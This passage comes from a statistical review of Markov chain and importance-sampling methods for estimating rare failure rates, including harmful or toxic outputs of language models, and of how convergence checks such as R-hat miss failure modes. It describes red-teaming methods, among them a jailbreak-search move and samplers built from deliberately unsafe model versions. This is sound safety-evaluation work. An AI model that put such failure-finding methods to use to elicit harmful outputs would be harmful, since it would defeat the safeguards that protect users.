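Here p(x) is the model's own probability for the completion and Z(λ) is the normalising constant. A negative λ favours high scores and a positive λ favours low ones. The moves come from transition path sampling, a method that physicists developed for sampling the trajectories of moving systems. One step works as follows:

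1. Pick one of the 100 token positions at random and keep the text up to that point.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Compute the score of the new text, φ(x′).
4. Move to x′ with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))). Otherwise stay at x.

The acceptance rule is simple because the model's probabilities cancel. Suppose the chain keeps an opening a and replaces the ending b with b′. The move is more likely in one direction than in the other, so the Metropolis ratio has to include the probabilities of proposing each ending:

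[ p(a) p(b′|a) e^(−λφ(x′)) / ( p(a) p(b|a) e^(−λφ(x)) ) ] × [ p(b|a) / p(b′|a) ] = e^(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))

A tester therefore needs only the texts and their scores. Dorman and colleagues point out that testers can use the method through an ordinary commercial interface, as long as it lets the model continue a partly written answer.

The score has to vary gradually. With a plain safe-or-unsafe label, almost every proposal would get the same score, and the tilt would give the chain no direction. For safety tests, one suggestion is to use a graded score instead, such as a count of words that tend to appear in unsafe text. An R-hat near 1 for the word count would show only that the chains agree on that count.

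### Ten tilts in each direction

Dorman and colleagues used ten tilts towards high scores and ten towards low ones, with 40,000 steps at each. Judging by their totals, they ran ten chains in each direction. Each chain starts from an ordinary completion and runs at the weakest tilt, and its last text becomes the starting point for the next tilt. Raising the tilt gradually lets each stage start close to its target, but the draws at different tilts are not independent because they come from the same chain.

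They discarded the first 10% of the steps as burn-in and computed the Gelman-Rubin statistic separately for each tilt. If it was 1.1 or more, they discarded every draw at that tilt. They combined the remaining draws with 200,000 ordinary completions and compared the result with 4.2 million directly sampled completions. The two approaches used about the same number of tokens, roughly 400 million each, because a step of the chain rewrites only 50 tokens on average.

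Direct sampling left many of the histogram's outer bins empty. The chains filled them and gave estimates for scores whose probability is orders of magnitude lower than those direct sampling reached. Many of the hardest texts were repetitive nonsense. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", and the model then writes "ru" dozens of times.

### The multistate Bennett estimator

The tilted draws contain far too many extreme texts, so each one has to count for less. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, an estimator from computational chemistry, treats all the draws as one big sample from a mixture of the tilted distributions. If there are N_k draws at tilt λ_k, a text x gets the weight

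w(x) = 1 / Σ_k [ N_k exp(−λ_k φ(x)) / Z(λ_k) ]

The probability of any event is the sum of the weights of the draws in which it occurs. The constants Z(λ_k) are unknown, but each of them is also an average that the same draws can estimate:

Z(λ_j) = Σ w(x) exp(−λ_j φ(x)), summed over all draws

The right-hand side depends on all the constants through w(x), so software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. The direct completions have λ = 0 and a constant of exactly 1, which fixes the scale.

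For example, suppose the score follows a standard normal distribution, and there are 1,000 direct draws and 1,000 draws at λ = −2. The tilted draws are centred on 2, and Z is e², or 7.39. A draw with a score of 0 gets a weight of about 1/1,135, slightly less than the 1/1,000 it would have in direct sampling alone. A draw with a score of 4 gets about 1/404,000. Around 23 of the tilted draws exceed 4, and their weights add up to roughly the correct probability, 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The direct draws alone would probably contain no score above 4.

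As in neural bridge sampling, neighbouring distributions have to overlap. For each pair of tilts, Dorman and colleagues computed the probability of finding a draw from one in the other. They used 0.03 as the minimum for neighbours, and all neighbouring pairs met it. But the weights and the overlap depend only on the score, so chains at two tilts can overlap well even if they contain different kinds of text.

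### What a pass at 1.1 allows

The filter uses V/W, without the square root in the usual R-hat formula. Its cutoff of 1.1 is therefore equivalent to an ordinary R-hat cutoff of about 1.05, which is stricter than 1.1 but well above the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

With ten chains, V/W = 1.1 corresponds to about ten effective draws per chain. A tilt can therefore pass when its 360,000 retained texts estimate the average score only as precisely as 100 independent texts would. It can also pass when one chain's average score differs from that of the other nine by a full standard deviation of the score.

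The filter removed at most about two of the 20 tilts in this experiment. Twenty tilts with 360,000 draws each make 7.2 million, and the direct completions bring the total to 7.4 million. Dorman and colleagues report using about 7 million of about 8 million completions, so burn-in explains most of the loss.

Which tilts it drops matters more than how many. Chains move least freely at the strongest tilts, which supply most of the draws in the far tail. If the score is again normally distributed, ten tilts from 0.5 to 5 with 360,000 draws each produce about 11,000 draws with a score above 7. Without the two strongest tilts, there are about 580. Dropping a tilt from the middle of the series can also leave its two neighbours with too little overlap.

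The filter also introduces a bias, because it keeps tilts on which the chains agree, and they may agree only because they all missed the same texts. Suppose each of the ten chains has a 10% chance of ending up, at some strong tilt, among texts of one kind that score well over a standard deviation above the rest. In 35% of runs no chain does, so the chains agree and the tilt passes. In nearly all other runs the chains disagree and the filter drops the tilt, so the samples it keeps at that tilt almost always lack those texts. This is a milder form of the bias from stopping when a check passes, because nobody reruns the tilt until it passes, and the weaker tilts may still include some of those texts.

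### Openings that never change

A chain can get stuck at its opening words. To change the second token, it has to cut the text after the first one, which happens in one step out of 100, or 400 times in 40,000 steps. The model then generates almost the whole text again, and the new text is usually ordinary. If one new text in 100,000 scores high enough for the chain to accept it, the chance of at least one such change in 40,000 steps is 0.4%. Dorman and colleagues recognise the problem and expect the draws to be strongly correlated near the beginning of the text.

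Such a move draws the entire text from the model's own distribution, which is fixed. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* proves that chains making only such moves can be very likely to pass the check wrongly at any fixed R-hat threshold above 1.

Increasing the tilt gradually makes the opening more important. At weak tilts a chain accepts most new texts, so its opening can still change. As the tilt grows, each chain settles on the opening it has at the time. If an opening leads to most of the extreme texts but is uncommon at the tilt where the chains settle, no chain may end up with it.

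The first token of each chain probably stayed the same from the first tilt to the last. In the main text, Dorman and colleagues describe a cut that regenerates the token at the chosen position and everything after it, which would allow the first token to change. In the appendix, however, they say that the first token cannot change. Their pseudocode, which they describe as the exact algorithm behind their main results, matches the appendix. It picks a number from 1 to the length of the text and keeps that many tokens, so it always keeps the first.

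The fixed first token hardly matters with this prompt, because the natural continuation of "rhinoc" is "eros" and nearly every chain would start with it. With a more open prompt, the consequences could be serious. Suppose the first token is A nine times out of ten and B otherwise, and that the chance of a very difficult text is 10⁻⁹ after A and 10⁻⁷ after B. The overall probability is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and more than nine tenths of it comes from B. All ten chains start with A 35% of the time. They then agree with one another, but the estimate can be about ten times too low. If one chain starts with B and its scores are much higher, the filter discards the tilt. Longer chains would not help, because a chain that starts with A can never reach B. An easy fix is to let the cut also fall before the first new token.

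### The cap on the readability score

Dorman and colleagues counted every score above 15 as 15. The index is normally a whole number from 1 to 14. They found that the cap also helped the chains move.

A calculation shows why the cap helps. Without it, a text with ten-word sentences and words averaging eight characters scores 21, and a text of ordinary four-letter words in a single 80-word sentence scores 37. At λ = −1, a chain at the second text would accept a move to the first about once in ten million attempts. With the cap, both texts score 15, so the chain always accepts the move.

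The cap also removes the difference that R-hat could have detected. If half of the chains write long nonsense words and the other half write endless sentences, the capped score is 15 in both halves, so the chains seem to agree. Severity had the same problem in the crosswind example. Monitoring either average word length or average sentence length separately would reveal the difference.

If every draw at a tilt scores 15, the statistic is undefined, and whether the tilt is kept depends on how the rule is coded. Dorman and colleagues state their rule both as removing tilts with a value of at least 1.1 and as accepting tilts with a value below 1.1. Most programming languages treat any comparison with an undefined number as false, so a script that follows the first wording would keep the tilt, while one that follows the second would drop it.

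### Error bars and half-length runs

Dorman and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling whole chains. They drew as many chains as they had, with replacement, and repeated the entire analysis, including the filter. They did this 100 times and used the spread of the results to get a 96% interval. Resampling whole chains is sensible because successive draws within a chain are so alike. But if none of the original chains contains a certain kind of text, none of the 100 repetitions does either, so the interval doesn't account for it.

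Repeating the filter can hide even a kind of text that one chain found. If one chain out of ten is far from the others, a resampled set leaves it out 35% of the time. Those sets pass the filter and keep the tilt. Sets that include that chain almost always fail and lose the tilt. As a result, practically none of the 100 results uses what the chain found at that tilt.

They also tested whether the chains were long enough by repeating the estimate with only the first half of the steps at each tilt. For most scores the estimate changed little, but some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that the tail estimates could still change substantially but are probably of the right order of magnitude. A change of nearly the estimate's own size could mean that the estimate halved when the run doubled in length, or that it rose from almost nothing. The order-of-magnitude conclusion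 holds only in the first case.

The changes were about as large as the half-width of the confidence interval, or slightly smaller. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend running longer chains rather than more chains, because longer chains reduce both the bias from unfinished convergence and the random error. If the missing texts depend on an opening that chains no longer change, running more chains would help more.

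There was no way to check the far tail against the truth, because the direct sample contained nothing there.

### A test with known answers

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), studied failures that were rare but could still be counted with enough computing. Wu and Hilton used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They drew random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or shuffled Spanish words, and always took the model's most likely next token. A failure occurred when this token matched a particular rare target. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, and selected usually 256 target tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had to estimate those frequencies with roughly 65,000 prompts.

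Their Markov chain method samples prompts from a tilted distribution:

q(x) = p(x) exp(M(x)/T) / Z

M(x) is the score the model gives the target token, and T sets the strength of the tilt. At each step, the chain picks a random position in the prompt. It uses the slope of M to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score, draws one of them, and accepts or rejects the new prompt. This move is adapted from a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

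They ran 32 chains for each target token. Each chain took 1,024 burn-in steps and then 2,048 more, which left 65,536 prompts across all 32 chains for the estimate. They do not report R-hat.

The estimate also needs the constant Z, and Wu and Hilton get it from the same draws. Since q(x) exp(−M(x)/T) = p(x)/Z, and p adds up to 1,

average of exp(−M/T) over q = 1/Z

The failure probability is then a ratio. The numerator is the sum of exp(−M/T) over the draws that produce the target token, and the denominator is the same sum over all the draws. (The last line of their printed pseudocode has the weight upside down, but the formula in the text is correct.)

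The reciprocal can be unreliable because the largest terms come from the prompts with the lowest scores, which the tilted chains seldom visit. Suppose the tilt raises the average of a normally distributed score by four standard deviations. Half of the terms' true average then comes from prompts that score below the original mean, and 65,536 independent draws would include about two of them. If the chains miss these prompts, the estimates of Z and the failure probability will be too high. Wu and Hilton found that the method of estimating Z made little difference in practice because most of the error came from other steps.

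They scored each estimate q̂ against the true value p with the loss p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The table shows the average loss over the eight prompt distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
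| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens independent | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling with Markov chains | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents direct sampling, which nearly always finds nothing at this budget. The third method splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. The fourth tilts each prompt token separately. The Markov chains can also find tokens that work only in combination, and Wu and Hilton think this is why the chains did best on the largest model.

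An estimator that was always too low by a factor of 3.8, or always too high by a factor of 11, would have a loss of 1.48. The losses behind this average vary widely. With four layers, the chains had a loss of 0.55 on one prompt distribution and 2.30 on another, where the constant guess had a loss of 2.49.

These losses are also lower than a tester could expect without knowing the true probabilities. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in a real test. They scored the original estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero, and found that both kinds of importance sampling often gave zero for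 the rarest tokens. Chains that have never found the target can still produce similar scores for it, so R-hat could be near 1 while the estimate is zero.

The true values are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the estimate of its probability has a relative error of nearly 50%.

Parulekar and Liu propose running the chains on the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, with multilevel splitting to reach the rare ones. This method gave fewer estimates of zero. On their most nearly symmetric measure of error, it had lower error than recombining activations for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about the same error for the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate.

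Their method still gave some estimates that were far too low. They attribute these mainly to the bell-shaped curves they used to approximate the distribution of activations, rather than to slow mixing. R-hat cannot detect this kind of error, because chains can explore an approximate distribution thoroughly and still give a wrong failure rate when real prompts follow a different distribution.

### Larger models

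Researchers studying larger models have mostly stopped using long chains. Eshra and colleagues use multilevel splitting with chains only ten states long to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens. Their estimates for ten open-weight models, all tested on the same prompt distribution, ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimate was 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. The Claude estimate took 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with that many prompts would produce about one failure on average.

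The open-weight models always output their most likely next token, so each prompt had only one possible answer. The two commercial models generated tokens partly at random. The method still works for them if each prompt in the chain keeps the answer it first received, because the prompt and its answer then form a single state. The resulting probability accounts for randomness in both the prompt and the answer.

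Eshra and colleagues checked these estimates against direct sampling. In each of four configurations, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. They also warn about ties, because their formula assumes that exactly a tenth of the prompts reach each threshold, and more can reach it when many answers have the same length. If 15% reach a threshold and the formula uses 10%, the estimate is a third too low.

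Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of harmful answers without a Markov chain. Their program generates many answers at once and gives each an equal share of the probability. Every few tokens it sorts the unfinished answers into groups, using the model's internal activations at first and a harmfulness score later. It then copies or removes answers until every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total probability equally among its members. The final estimate is the total probability of the harmful answers. It is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but poor groups make it very noisy.

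They tested the method on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a larger relative of the model in Dorman and colleagues' study. For one prompt, more than a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The average of 40 runs with one of the best groupings was 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, only 4% higher. The closeness is partly luck, because the direct estimate is based on about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by 28%. The standard deviation between runs was 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the estimate. Only 3% of the runs found no toxic story, whereas direct sampling of the same size would find none 84% of the time. But the method reduced the variance by only about half compared with direct sampling.

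The advantage is less clear for Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues estimated how often it answers harmful requests, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. The average of the five runs was off by 14% for a disinformation request, 16% for a hate request and 26% for an illegal goods request. The rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for direct sampling to work. Five direct runs of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28% on the same three requests.

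They also raise a problem for chains on failures, which is that testers sometimes change their definition of a failure after collecting the samples. On the "rhinoc" prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reused the old samples. Their own method, with activations guiding the early groups, gave estimates within about 2% of the direct figure. Two methods that had built a special sampler for the original threshold gave estimates about 60% too low. One of these was the importance sampler of Angell and colleagues, which draws from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and needs only 500 samples for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. A chain restricted to the original failures would contain none of the newly added ones. Tilted chains are more flexible because they also visit texts below the original threshold.

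Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) provide a larger set of known answers in *PosteriorBench*. They generated a billion short replies with Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts, and searched them for seven simple patterns, such as swear words or Chinese characters. From the results they chose 21 tasks with failure probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The matching replies are independent draws from the true failure distribution.

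Xun and colleagues can use these replies to measure errors in both directions. They check how much probability the sampler gives to true failures, which reveals missing kinds of failure, and how likely the sampler's own failures are under the original model, which reveals unrealistic ones. They point out that some earlier studies used only the sampler's own output, which can miss regions that the sampler rarely visits. R-hat can miss these regions too, because it is also computed only from the sampler's output.

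None of the methods tested gave accurate results with little compute. Instructing the model to misbehave took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training the model on true failures kept improving the match, but it caught up only after about a million runs, many of which were used to find the failures.

They did not test Markov chains, but they have published all the replies. A tester could run chains on the same model and prompts, compute R-hat, and compare the chains' output with the true failures. Even the rarest tasks have about 500 true failures, enough for a 95% chance of including any given kind of failure that makes up at least 0.6% of the total.

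## Checks and samplers for separated failure modes

R-hat sometimes passes chains that disagree, because it uses just one number from each draw and because a single stray chain among many hardly changes it. Newer statistics compare chains more thoroughly and catch many of these cases. But if every chain has missed a failure mode, the tester needs a sampler that moves between modes, or evidence from outside the chains.

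### Nested R-hat for many short chains

A graphics processor can run thousands of short chains almost as quickly as one. In *Nested R-hat*, Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) show why ordinary R-hat doesn't suit these short chains. A chain's mean varies between runs partly because of its starting point and partly because of its random moves, and R-hat measures both together. A sufficient burn-in removes the effect of the starting point, but the random moves still matter in a short chain. On one curved target, 512 chains needed only one draw each after burn-in to match the precision of 100 independent draws, yet R-hat could still be above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain.

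Their remedy is to run K groups of M chains. The chains in a group start at the same point but use different random numbers. Averaging over the group divides the variance from random moves by M and leaves the variance from the starting point unchanged. The statistic is

nested R-hat = √(1 + B/W)

where B is now the variance of the K group means and W is the average variance within a group. If the tester uses one draw per chain, the random moves contribute exactly 1/M to B/W. The cutoff is therefore √(1 + 1/M + τ), where τ is the tolerance for the remaining effect of the starting points. With M = 128 and τ = 0.0001, it is about 1.004.

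Margossian and colleagues ran 2,048 chains in 16 groups on six target distributions. One target had 100 dimensions and two well-separated peaks of unequal weight. Each chain stayed at one peak, and nested R-hat remained high even after 1,000 burn-in steps. On the other targets, estimates that met the cutoff had errors close to those expected from converged chains.

Grouping chains reduces the number of distinct starting points, and Margossian and colleagues attribute many of R-hat's failures on targets with several peaks to having too few of them. For 2,048 chains, they recommend between 8 and 256 groups. If one start in a hundred lands in a particular failure mode, 16 groups all miss it 85% of the time, and 256 groups all miss it 8% of the time. With 2,048 distinct starts, the chance of missing it would be about one in a billion.

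They also calculated how widely the starting points must be spread when the target has a single normal peak. Suppose there are 16 chains per group, the tester accepts B/W up to 0.1, and the bias should be at most 0.14 standard deviations. If the starting points are centred five standard deviations from the target's mean, their standard deviation must be at least 6.8 times the target's.

### Local R-hat

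Rank-normalised R-hat compares the centres and spreads of the chains, so it can pass chains that differ in other ways. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, compare the whole distribution of the monitored quantity. They choose a value x, replace each draw with 1 if it is at most x and 0 otherwise, and compute R-hat on the zeros and ones. Let F_j(x) be the proportion of chain j's draws that are at most x. For m long chains, the result is

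R(x) = √( 1 + Σ (F_j(x) − F_k(x))² / (m Σ F_j(x)(1 − F_j(x))) )

The upper sum runs over all pairs of chains, and the lower sum over all chains. Local R-hat is the largest value of R(x) over all x.

In one test, three chains followed an exponential distribution and the fourth a uniform distribution with the same mean and the same average distance from the median. Only local R-hat detected the difference. Moins and colleagues concede that such combinations may never occur in practice.

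Local R-hat also detects a single stray chain, which is a more useful advantage for failure sampling. Suppose 31 chains are in the upper tail of the crosswind example and one is in the lower tail. At x = 0, F is 1 for the stray chain and 0 for the others, so the sum in the denominator is zero and local R-hat is infinite. Rank-normalised R-hat still passes at a threshold of 1.1.

Taking the largest of many values raises the result even when the chains have converged. Moins and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold of 1.02 for four chains and 1.03 for eight, and their simulations give a threshold of about 1.06 for 20. At these thresholds, the check wrongly flags about 5% of converged runs with an effective sample size of 400.

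Local R-hat can still be low enough to pass for a poor run. On the eight-schools model in its hard-to-sample form, local R-hat was below 1.02 in a substantial number of the 50 runs. Its value also depends on the quantity monitored. With two chains in each tail, local R-hat for severity is only about 1.0001.

A multivariate version compares several numbers at once, but for d numbers it has to check 2ᵈ⁻¹ combinations of directions. Moins and colleagues did this for up to six numbers and suggested monitoring the log density when there are many more. But failure modes that mirror each other can't be distinguished by their log density.

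### R-star

Lambert and Vehtari (2020), in *R-star*, test whether a machine-learning classifier can tell which chain produced a draw. The classifier can use every number in the draw, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Cut each chain in half, as for split R-hat, and call the resulting number of chains N.
2. Put a random 70% of each chain's draws in a training set and the rest in a test set.
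3. Train the classifier to predict the chain from the draw. Lambert and Vehtari recommend two methods based on decision trees.
4. Multiply the classifier's accuracy on the test set by N. The result is R-star.

Guessing at random is right 1/N of the time, so R-star is about 1 when the classifier finds no difference between the chains.

In one experiment, each draw contained two numbers. They were independent in three chains and had a correlation of 0.9 in the fourth, but each number alone had the same distribution in every chain. R-hat was below 1.001 and the effective sample sizes were above 7,000, but the average R-star was 1.14 with one classifier and 1.27 with the other. In another experiment, one chain's standard deviation was a third of the others'. With 16 or more chains, the median R-hat was below 1.01, while R-star was at least 1.10 even with 32 chains.

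When chains are stuck in separate modes, a perfect classifier can identify the mode each draw came from but can only guess among the chains in that mode. If a mode contains g of the N chains, the classifier is right for 1/g of their draws, which adds (g/N) × (1/g) = 1/N to the total accuracy. R-star therefore equals the number of modes the chains have found. The table gives the values for long chains in the crosswind example.

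| Chains and monitored quantity | Rank-normalised R-hat | Local R-hat | R-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in each tail, crosswind | 1.7 | infinite | 2 |
| 31 in the upper tail and one in the lower, crosswind | 1.1 | infinite | 2 |
| Two in each tail, severity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All in the upper tail, crosswind | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Real classifiers are less reliable. When Lambert and Vehtari recalculated R-star 100 times on the same chains of 500 draws, four results were below 1 even though the chains differed. On models with thousands of parameters, R-star took much longer to compute than R-hat. Thinning the draws or leaving out some parameters saves time but can hide differences between the chains.

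### Why comparing chains cannot reveal an unvisited mode

The last row of the table would look the same for any other statistic. Suppose a second aircraft fails only when the crosswind exceeds 4, so it has no lower tail. The tester runs four chains of 10,000 steps on each aircraft, starting at 4.1 and using the same random numbers for both aircraft. The two sets of chains can differ only if one of the 40,000 candidates falls below −4.2, which has a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻¹².

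In every other case the draws are identical, and so is any statistic computed from them. A check that raises an alarm in 5% of runs on the second aircraft therefore also raises one in 5% of runs on the first, to within 5 × 10⁻¹². No threshold or classifier can change this, so the tester has to try inputs that these chains would not reach.

### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering runs chains on a series of distributions at once and swaps states between them. Chains on the easier distributions cross between modes, and the swaps carry their states to the chain on the target. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) describes the usual version, which flattens the target by raising its density to powers between 0 and 1. Flattening doesn't fill the gap between failure modes, because the failure density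 is zero at every harmless input and zero to any positive power is still zero.

The tilted distributions p(x) exp(−b d(x)) from neural bridge sampling suit failures better, with the input distribution at one end of the series and the failure distribution at the other. Suppose one chain has tilt b₁ and is at distance d₁ from failure, and its neighbour has tilt b₂ and is at distance d₂. They exchange states with probability

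min(1, exp((b₁ − b₂)(d₁ − d₂)))

If the chain with the stronger tilt is further from failure, the exchange always happens. If the chain with tilt 1 is at distance 2 and the chain with tilt 2 is at distance 0.5, the exchange happens with probability e⁻¹·⁵, or about 22%.

The tester can check what share of proposed exchanges succeed between each pair of neighbours. If the share is near zero for any pair, states can't pass that point in the series. Frequent exchanges between neighbours don't guarantee that states travel the whole way, so the tester should also count round trips, in which a state goes from the failure distribution to the input distribution and back. In the crosswind example, each return brings a roughly independent choice of tail, so about 400 round trips would give an effective sample size of around 400 for estimating the tails' shares.

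### When tempering is slow

Woodard and colleagues prove a lower bound on the spectral gap, which is larger for chains that mix faster. They divide the inputs into J regions, each with a single peak. For N + 1 distributions, the bound is

gap ≥ γᴶ⁺³ δ² / (2¹² (N + 1)⁴ J³) × G₀ × G₁

G₁ is the smallest gap of any chain confined to one region, and G₀ measures how well the chain on the easiest distribution moves between regions. δ is the overlap between neighbouring distributions. The remaining factor, γ, is small if some region has a much smaller share of an easier distribution than of a harder one.

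The bound shows which conditions matter, but it is too loose to determine how long a run should be. With ten distributions and two regions, it is at most about one in 330 million even if γ, δ, G₀ and G₁ are all 1. The theory has since improved. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) studies a related method in which a single chain moves between the distributions. For certain mixtures, its bound on the running time grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, the distance between components and the logarithm of the required accuracy.

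Tempering can fail when γ is small. A companion paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (2009), attributes this to peaks that are much taller and narrower than the others. According to the paper, common convergence diagnostics will not detect the resulting slow mixing.

Suppose a target in 100 dimensions has two equally probable normal peaks, one with half the standard deviation of the other. Raising the density to a power β below 1 flattens it, but also multiplies the ratio of the narrow peak's probability to the wide one's by 0.5^(100(1 − β)). The narrow peak holds about 0.1% of the probability at β = 0.9 and about 10⁻¹⁵ at β = 0.5. Chains on the flatter distributions can therefore move freely and still never find the narrow peak. *Conditions for Rapid and Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (Woodard, 2007) proves that for certain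 mixtures of this kind, mixing is slow as the dimension grows, regardless of how many temperatures are used or how they are chosen.

The misleading score from the landing example causes the same problem with tilted distributions. The lower tail holds 30% of the failures, but only 2% of the tilted distribution at b = 3, 0.02% at b = 1 and 0.001% at b = 0. States can make many round trips through the upper tail, with good exchange rates and an R-hat near 1, before any chain finds the lower tail. With the original score, the lower side's share changes only from 46% at b = 0 to 30% among failures, and tempering works well.

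### Coupled chains

A different approach removes the bias from burn-in. Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé, building on work by Glynn and Rhee, run two chains, X and Y, with shared random numbers. Each follows the correct rule on its own, but the shared numbers give them a chance to meet, after which they stay together. X runs one step ahead, so they meet at the first time T when X_T = Y_{T−1}. For a monitored quantity h, the simplest estimate is

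H = h(X₀) + Σ (h(X_t) − h(Y_{t−1})), summed from t = 1 to T − 1

Y_{t−1} has the same distribution as X_{t−1}, so each term is, on average, the change in h from one step of the chain to the next. Adding all these changes to the average of h at the start gives its average under the target. The terms are zero after the chains meet, so the tester can stop there. If the meeting time isn't too variable, the estimate is exactly unbiased. The tester can average the estimates from many independent pairs of chains and compute an ordinary standard error.

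As with splitting, an unbiased estimate is guaranteed to be right only on average over infinitely many runs, and a short run can give a misleading result. Suppose a chain crosses from the upper tail to the lower with probability 0.00003 per step and back with probability 0.00007, so that in the long run it spends 70% of its time in the upper tail. Let h be 1 in the upper tail and 0 in the lower. Suppose also that both chains start in the upper tail and, for simplicity, that chains in the same tail meet immediately.

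In 99.997% of runs, the chains meet immediately and the estimate is 1. In the remaining 0.003%, X crosses first and the chains stay apart for about 10,000 steps, each of which subtracts 1 from the estimate. The average is 1 − 0.00003 × 10,000 = 0.7, which is the correct value. But a tester who runs 1,000 pairs has a 97% chance of getting 1 every time, with a standard error of zero.

Long meeting times are a useful warning of slow mixing only if some pairs of chains start in different modes. Margossian and colleagues add that it isn't always possible to design moves that make chains meet quickly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for example, has a coupled version that works well only on fairly easy targets.

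### Tests based on the slope of the density

Some tests compare the draws with the target instead of with other chains. They use the slope of the log density, called the score, which is different from the score that measures closeness to failure in splitting. The slope doesn't depend on the normalising constant, so the tester can calculate it without knowing the failure rate. One group of these tests, called Stein methods, can also remove badly biased draws from the start of a chain. Margossian and colleagues caution that these methods can require a lot of computation in high dimensions, and that removing draws can't repair a chain that is too short.

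Wenliang and Kanagawa pointed out that a test comparing the slopes of log densities cannot detect whether chains put the right proportion of draws in each of several separate failure modes. If the chains put a proportion w of their draws in the upper tail, the density of those draws is p(x) times a constant that depends on w. Taking logarithms turns the constant into an added term, which has no slope, so the slope in both tails is −x for every w. The test therefore gives the same result whether the upper tail holds 70% of the draws, half of them or all of them.

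Smooth targets have nearly the same problem. Take the two peaks at −5 and 5 from the four-chain example, and suppose the true proportions are 70% and 30% but the draws are split equally. The average squared difference between the two slopes is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, because the slopes differ only around 0, where almost no draws fall. Moving both peaks by a hundredth of a standard deviation would produce a difference 50 times as large. These tests can be good at checking the shape of each mode, but the tester has to check the proportions another way.

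### Starting points from an independent search

If a separate search finds a new kind of failure, the tester can start a chain there and compare it with the others. The search should look for variety as well as for severe or likely failures, because many optimisers return to the same failure. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts whether an untested input will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. One of their rules chooses the next test by maximising

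σ(x) × p(x)^(1/(αt))

where σ(x) is the model's uncertainty, t is the number of the round and α is a constant. Early tests favour likely inputs. As t grows, the exponent approaches zero and the search moves to wherever the model is most uncertain. Two other rules refine the boundary of the predicted failure region and draw tests from inside it.

Moss and colleagues apply the method to a runway detector with two inputs, approach angle and distance to the runway. A search can cover two inputs fairly thoroughly, but not a sequence of 1,000 disturbances. The time to fit the model also grows as the cube of the number of tests. Even with two inputs, the search can miss a failure region small enough to lie between the tested points.

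As with optimised starts, the tester still has to estimate the modes' proportions separately.

### State-dependent importance sampling

An estimate from a different kind of sampler can expose a mode that the Markov chains missed. Delecki and colleagues built an importance sampler in which a neural network takes the current state of the simulated system and returns the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. The program draws the next disturbance from that distribution. Each run's weight is the product, over all time steps, of the disturbance's original probability density divided by its density under the new distribution.

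The sampler keeps a set of runs and repeatedly proposes replacements from the network's current distribution. It accepts or rejects them with a Metropolis rule for a smoothed version of the failure distribution, then retrains the network on the set. The final estimate uses the importance weights of all the proposed runs, including the rejected ones.

Delecki and colleagues tested it on four systems, with ten trials per system and 50,000 simulations per trial. They compared it with direct sampling and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the draws closest to failure. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the failure probability, with the reported spread.

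| System | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car and pedestrian | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −5 ± 27 |
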